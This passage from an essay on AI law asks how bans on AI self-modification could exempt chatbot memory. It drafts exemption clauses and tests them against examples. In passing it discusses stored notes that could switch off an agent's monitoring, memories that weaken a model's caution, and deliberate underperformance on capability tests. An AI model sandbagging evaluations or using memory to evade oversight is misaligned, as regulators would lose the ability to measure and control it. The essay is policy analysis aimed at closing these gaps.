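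In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI, Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) warn that a few words can greatly change a law's reach. They also found that drafters often reuse definitions without seeing the assumptions behind them. Copying New Mexico's exclusion into a ban on self-modification could exempt the systems the ban was meant to stop.

Rhode Island's version is safer, but it fits chatbot memory awkwardly because OpenAI can't plan for one caterer's peanut allergy. The company could write in advance that ChatGPT saves food restrictions and uses them in recipes, and a similar sentence could cover her profile, her request for blunt criticism and her lesson about supplier quotes. But "the assistant saves lessons from its work" would also cover a library of lessons on training better AI. An exemption therefore needs conditions on what the memory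 can do, in addition to planning and paperwork.

Both states' bills also exclude some chatbots from the high-risk class. New Mexico's committee limited this exemption to chatbots whose users explicitly accept a use policy and which take no "autonomous action without consumer intervention". If saving a user's peanut allergy without being asked is an autonomous action, a chatbot could lose its exemption by adding memory. The bills also exempt databases and data storage, so a company might call its memory store a database. That would probably exempt the store but not the assistant that reads it.

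### Thresholds a company can check in advance

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, should not be defined by the disaster AGI might cause. If a law forbids "whatever leads to human extinction", nobody will be left to enforce it once it is broken. The lawyer who wrote the post wants bans to name specific precursors and make companies liable for violations, whether or not they were intentional.

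The precedent is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. For AI, the lawyer offers possible equivalents only as illustrations, including the ability to replicate without help and the ability to deceive people systematically.

The point about extinction is weaker than it seems, because a law against systems that "could lead to" superintelligence, like the Sanders-Casar bill, can apply long before any disaster. Its weakness is that a company can't tell beforehand which systems the law covers. When a reader objected that many proposals already limit computing power, the lawyer agreed that the original claim was too broad.

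Exemptions need the same precision, with conditions a company can check when it saves a note. It can check whether the note stays in one account and whether the user can delete it. An exemption for "harmless memory" would depend on the note's later effects, which the company can't be sure of in advance. If liability didn't depend on intent, a company that misjudged its exemption in good faith would still have broken the law.

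However, the amount of text in a chatbot's memory, unlike an amount of plutonium, doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. A legislator could cap the number or length of notes, but "Has a peanut allergy" takes up about as much space as a line on how to avoid monitoring. Precise limits can also miss their purpose. One commenter on the post compared AI bans with the former American ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features. The lawyer thought the list made that law workable, but the commenter thought many of the features concerned a gun's looks and pointed out that hunting rifles at least as powerful stayed legal.

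### An exemption for stored user data

The draft exemptions below are original wording, written here to see how such clauses might work. They come from no bill. The shortest covers user data:

> A system does not modify or improve itself by storing information about a user, including the user's preferences, outside its weights and source code, or by using that information to answer the same user.

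A ban would need an exemption for chatbot memory if it forbade a system to "modify" or "improve" itself and didn't specify whether stored notes were part of the system. The Beijing statement on red lines doesn't specify this. New York's A3356 wouldn't need the exemption, because it covers only changes to source code.

The draft exemption covers the stored peanut allergy and the automatic profile, including details that the service inferred. It also covers the request for blunt criticism, because of the words "including the user's preferences." It does not cover the lesson about supplier quotes, which isn't about the user.

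To use the exemption, a company would have to show where it keeps the assistant's notes and what they are about. Fingerprints of the weights and code would help show where the notes are kept. To check what the notes are about, inspectors would have to read them, and many are private. Inspectors could avoid reading most of the private notes by holding conversations from test accounts and reading what the assistant saved.

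The obvious way to abuse an exemption for user preferences is to write everything as a preference. An AI company could rewrite its engineer's lesson about unstable training as "Prefers a lower learning rate whenever a training run becomes unstable." The sentence would now be about a user, but it would still help build the next model just as much. The inferred line "Prefers orders to go out without confirmation" would also qualify for the exemption. A drafter could exclude "directions for performing a task", but that would also exclude the request for blunt criticism.

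### An exemption with listed conditions

A longer draft puts limits on the memory instead of describing its subject:

> A system does not modify or improve itself by saving or using a memory if:
>
> (a) the system uses the memory only for the user it came from;
>
> (b) that user can read the whole memory and delete any part of it;
>
> (c) the memory contains no executable code;
>
> (d) nobody uses the memory to train a model's weights; and
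>
> (e) the memory cannot change a permission, a safety setting or a monitoring tool.

The "and" before the last condition matters as much as it does in Rhode Island. If it were "or", as in New Mexico, a program that switched off an agent's monitoring would be exempt as long as the user could delete the program.

This draft exemption suits the broadest bans, such as a ban on AI that "learns" or on any lasting change in behaviour. It protects the stored memories of the peanut allergy and the request for blunt criticism. Unlike the user-data exemption, it also protects the lesson about supplier quotes, unless the assistant stores that lesson as a small program. It covers the caterer's profile only if she can read all of it.

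A company could use ordinary tests and records to prove that it meets most of the conditions. Its staff could save an invented fact, such as an allergy to a nonexistent fruit, in one account and ask about it from another. They could also compare the text that reaches the model with the text on the user's memory page, scan stored memories for code, and keep records of what went into each round of training.

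Condition (e) can protect permissions that software outside the model enforces, because no stored sentence can change them. But Guo and colleagues found that harmless memories made older models comply with more harmful requests, so probably no memory feature could meet a condition that memories never weaken the model's own caution. A drafter who wants an exemption that companies can use has to limit the condition to settings that software enforces and accept that memories will still affect the model's judgement.

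The ban on executable code might restrict the form of what an assistant stores more than what the assistant can do. A language model can follow instructions in ordinary sentences, so an assistant could store an exact description of a program and write the program again whenever it needed it. The ban would still stop one kind of abuse, in which code runs without passing through the model, but it limits an assistant much less than a non-programmer might expect.

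A larger gap is that an AI laboratory could give one account to an agent and let it collect 10,000 lessons on running experiments. The notes would serve one user, who could read and delete them all, and they would contain no code and change no safety settings. The laboratory would meet every condition while using the notes to build its next model faster.

### An exemption for changes that add little ability

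The last draft closes that gap by measuring what changes do:

> A change to a system is not self-modification if approved tests show that this change, together with all others since the system's last approval, adds less than the threshold amount to its ability to do AI research, break into computers or evade human control.

This exemption would be most useful in a ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, a phrase Reason quotes from the Sanders-Casar bill. All four of the caterer's notes would qualify, including the supplier lesson written as a program, because calculating a price per kilogram does nothing for AI research. The laboratory's 10,000 lessons might not qualify. The draft exemption applies regardless of where the company stores the change, so it could also exempt retraining a model to spell Welsh place names.

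A regulator would have to choose the tests and the threshold. Cavello and colleagues note that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened American agencies' power to interpret unclear laws. Congress would therefore be wise to give the regulator this job explicitly, rather than risk writing "substantial" and hoping that courts accept an agency's reading.

Proving that a gain is small takes a lot of testing. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of research tasks an assistant completes, and that it now completes about half. If testers give n separate tasks to the assistant without the change and n to the assistant with it, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically shifts the difference between the two scores, is

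√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

With 100 tasks for each version, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Two identical scores would therefore not rule out a gain well above the threshold. The company would need about 770 tasks for each version to reduce the margin to 5 points. Giving both versions the same tasks would lower that number somewhat, but realistic AI research tasks can take many hours each, so a small company might not be able to afford the tests.

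The draft counts all changes since the last approval because small gains add up. Ten updates worth 4 points each would pass separately but together take the assistant from 50% to 90%. Nobody can test every customer's notes after every conversation, so the company would test the memory feature with the most useful library it could build. Sanders and Casar similarly include systems that people could "easily" modify to reach human-level ability. Both approaches judge a system by how capable it could readily become, which may be far beyond its ability when it goes on sale.

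A company could cheat by building a poor library for the test, or by training the assistant to do badly on research tasks that looked like tests. The regulator could guard against a poor library by writing the library itself. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, since a low score can also mean that the assistant lacks the ability.

The table compares how the drafts treat the four test cases. None of the drafts would make an assistant lawful if a law forbids its underlying model for other reasons.

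| | Stored user data | Listed conditions | Little added ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Automatic profile | Protected, even where the service inferred the details | Protected if the user can read all of it | Protected |
| Standing instruction | Protected as a preference | Protected unless it can change a safety setting | Protected |
| Task lesson | Not protected | Protected as a sentence but not as a program | Protected for supplier quotes; a large library depends on the tests |

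### Five hard cases

ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that the assistant still uses. The user-data exemption would protect a profile containing such details, but the listed conditions would exclude it. OpenAI could qualify by letting users download every stored passage that might enter the model's context. The conditions shouldn't require access to the index used to find those passages, because an index often consists of long lists of numbers that would be meaningless to a user.

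A company might object that a full profile reveals how its system chooses what to remember. The Rhode Island and New Mexico bills let companies leave trade secrets out of the documents they must hand over. If a ban included the same protection, a company could claim the exemption while hiding the part of the memory that an inspector most needed to see. Companies should be allowed to withhold trade secrets, but those that do should not qualify for this exemption.

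Shared memory is a problem because condition (a) ties each memory to one user. If one parent tells a family assistant that their daughter can't eat peanuts, the other parent should get a safe recipe too. The drafter could define "user" as everyone on an account, but an employer might have 50,000 people on its account. Limiting the number of people would help. The committee version of the New Mexico Legislature's bill excuses some organisations from impact assessments if, among other conditions, their system affects fewer than fifty consumers. The original version's threshold was based on fifty full-time employees instead. Counting the people affected makes more sense for memory, since a firm with ten employees can serve millions.

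With a limit of fifty, a family or a small catering team could share its notes if every member could read them and at least one could delete them. A research group at an AI laboratory might also fit under the limit, which would contain the damage from a wrong note but do little to slow the group's work on a new model. Lessons that a large company shares among all its staff would have to qualify for an exemption under the ability test.

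Gemini and Claude can both import memories from other assistants. If the caterer moves her own notes from one to the other, the listed conditions should cover them, because the notes still come from her and serve only her. But the import tool accepts any text she pastes, and another firm could sell her a file of tested lessons. Tablan and colleagues found that one model can benefit from another's notes, so an import could give an assistant in a minute lessons that might otherwise have taken it months to learn. The receiving company could scan the text for code and show it to the user before use, and the ability test should include a large imported library. A ban on systems that change "on their own" might not apply, because a person chose and pasted the text.

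Condition (d) causes a problem when a company trains on chats. Suppose the caterer's assistant saves a note about her peanut allergy in March, and in September the company includes the note in the training data for its next model. Under the current wording, the note would lose its exemption in September, although it does the same thing as before. Two customers with identical allergy notes could get different legal results because one had left a training setting on. Better wording would be "this exemption does not cover the use of a memory to train a model's weights." The note would then stay lawful, and a regulator would judge the training separately. The regulator should also judge training on the conversation in which she mentioned peanuts, even if the company doesn't use the note. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by training on the original chat.

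The drafts differ most on an assistant that records its own task lessons. The user-data exemption protects none of these lessons, so it would forbid even a useful note about supplier prices. The listed conditions protect all of them if they are plain text in one account, so they would permit a library for AI research. The ability test can distinguish the note from the library, but it is expensive. A drafter could let ordinary accounts rely on the listed conditions and require the ability test only when an account holds a large library about AI development. Someone would have to define "large", and a laboratory might spread its lessons over many accounts to avoid the test, so the limit should apply to everything one organisation controls.

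### Loopholes and the cost of withdrawing memory

Every exemption gives company lawyers a possible way around the ban. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* compares this to multinational companies that arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law while still achieving most of what the law was meant to prevent. The lawyer figuratively calls this "80%" avoidance, and thinks society can tolerate it in tax but not in a ban on AGI.

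One commenter proposed that governments publish a long list of forbidden activities, with a catch-all forbidding any new way of building a superintelligence. The lawyer answered that companies would tell their lawyers to find a way round the text. That reply seems too pessimistic, because Britain's tax law has had a general rule against abusive schemes since 2013. A ban could likewise deny its exemptions to a memory feature that a company had designed mainly to avoid the ban. But such a rule is necessarily vague, which is much harder to defend when a violation can lead to prison.

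Without an exemption, a cautious company might remove memory altogether. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users then spent one minute a week retyping details, they would lose a total of 20 million hours a week. The one-minute figure is an assumption, and many people would lose no time, but someone who forgot to retype an allergy could be seriously harmed.

Withdrawing memory features would also improve safety less than it seems to. The caterer could keep her four notes in a document and paste them into every new chat. The model would receive the same text and, apart from random variation, give much the same answers. An engineer at an AI laboratory could do this too, though copying by hand would be an obstacle for a group of agents working through thousands of experiments overnight. A general ban on memory would therefore slow automated research somewhat while inconveniencing a very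 large number of people who do no research.

However, wrongly exempting a library that helps an AI escape human control is a more serious mistake than wrongly forbidding the peanut note, because Congress can correct the ban on the note the following year but may have no chance to correct the exemption. Another commenter on the post therefore argued that a ban should start too broad and be narrowed as people learn more, since a perfect definition might come too late. This argument is strong for AI laboratories but weak for a saved allergy, which regulators already know enough about. The lawyer also expects governments to reject any ban that blocks ordinary progress, so starting too broad could result in no ban.

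Memory could be exempt from a ban and still be subject to oversight. In the United Kingdom, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit superintelligence and create powers to "monitor and restrict" its precursors, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. A regulator with such powers could leave a caterer's chatbot memory alone, require an AI laboratory to report on the lessons its agents collect, and restrict that collection if it began to speed up research. The bill is unlikely to become law soon, because the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Parliament very rarely finds time to pass these, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

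### Narrowing the definition instead

A drafter could avoid most of these difficulties by defining self-modification more narrowly. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, does something close to this. According to the bill-summary site Congress Docket, the bill defines superintelligence by long-term autonomous operation, superhuman performance across domains, and "potential self-modification to circumvent human control". The phrase "to circumvent human control" matters because a saved allergy changes what an assistant recommends for dinner but doesn't help it circumvent anyone's control.

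Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they deployed an advanced system without taking part. It doesn't ban self-modification, but a ban could still borrow its approach. For example, the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill could replace the phrase about a system modifying its own functions with one about modifying itself to escape human control. The bill's separate item on AI research would still cover faster development.

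A ban devoted to self-modification would need to include both dangers. One possible definition, again original wording, is:

> "Self-modification" means a change that an AI system makes to itself or its successor and that substantially increases its ability to develop AI, or reduces people's ability to monitor, correct or stop it.

This definition excludes all four of the caterer's notes. It would cover a stored line that let a company's agent switch off its own monitoring, as well as a large enough library of research lessons, although applying the word "substantially" would again require a threshold and tests. The definition also omits user approval because the danger extends beyond the user.

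Narrowing the definition has a practical advantage over adding an exemption. Prosecutors normally have to prove that conduct fits the definition of an offence, but a defendant relying on an exception often has to produce some evidence for it. With a narrow definition, a small company whose assistant remembers allergies might never have to prepare a case. An exemption can also widen a ban by accident. If Congress exempted "stored user data", a court could infer that Congress thought the ban covered other stored text, including the lesson about supplier quotes.

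Exemptions do settle particular questions clearly. Without one, a company reading the definition above would still have to judge whether its memory feature "substantially" increased anything. Cavello and colleagues observe that the terms placed alongside a definition often determine what a law covers, so a definition that works in one bill may fail if it is copied into another without those terms. The safest draft would probably combine the narrow definition with one sentence of explanation: "For the avoidance of doubt, saving a fact or preference to answer the same user is not self-modification unless it has one of these effects." The final condition prevents a company from exempting a research lesson by calling it a preference, and the words "for the avoidance of doubt" make it harder for a court to infer that the ban covers every kind of memory the sentence leaves out.
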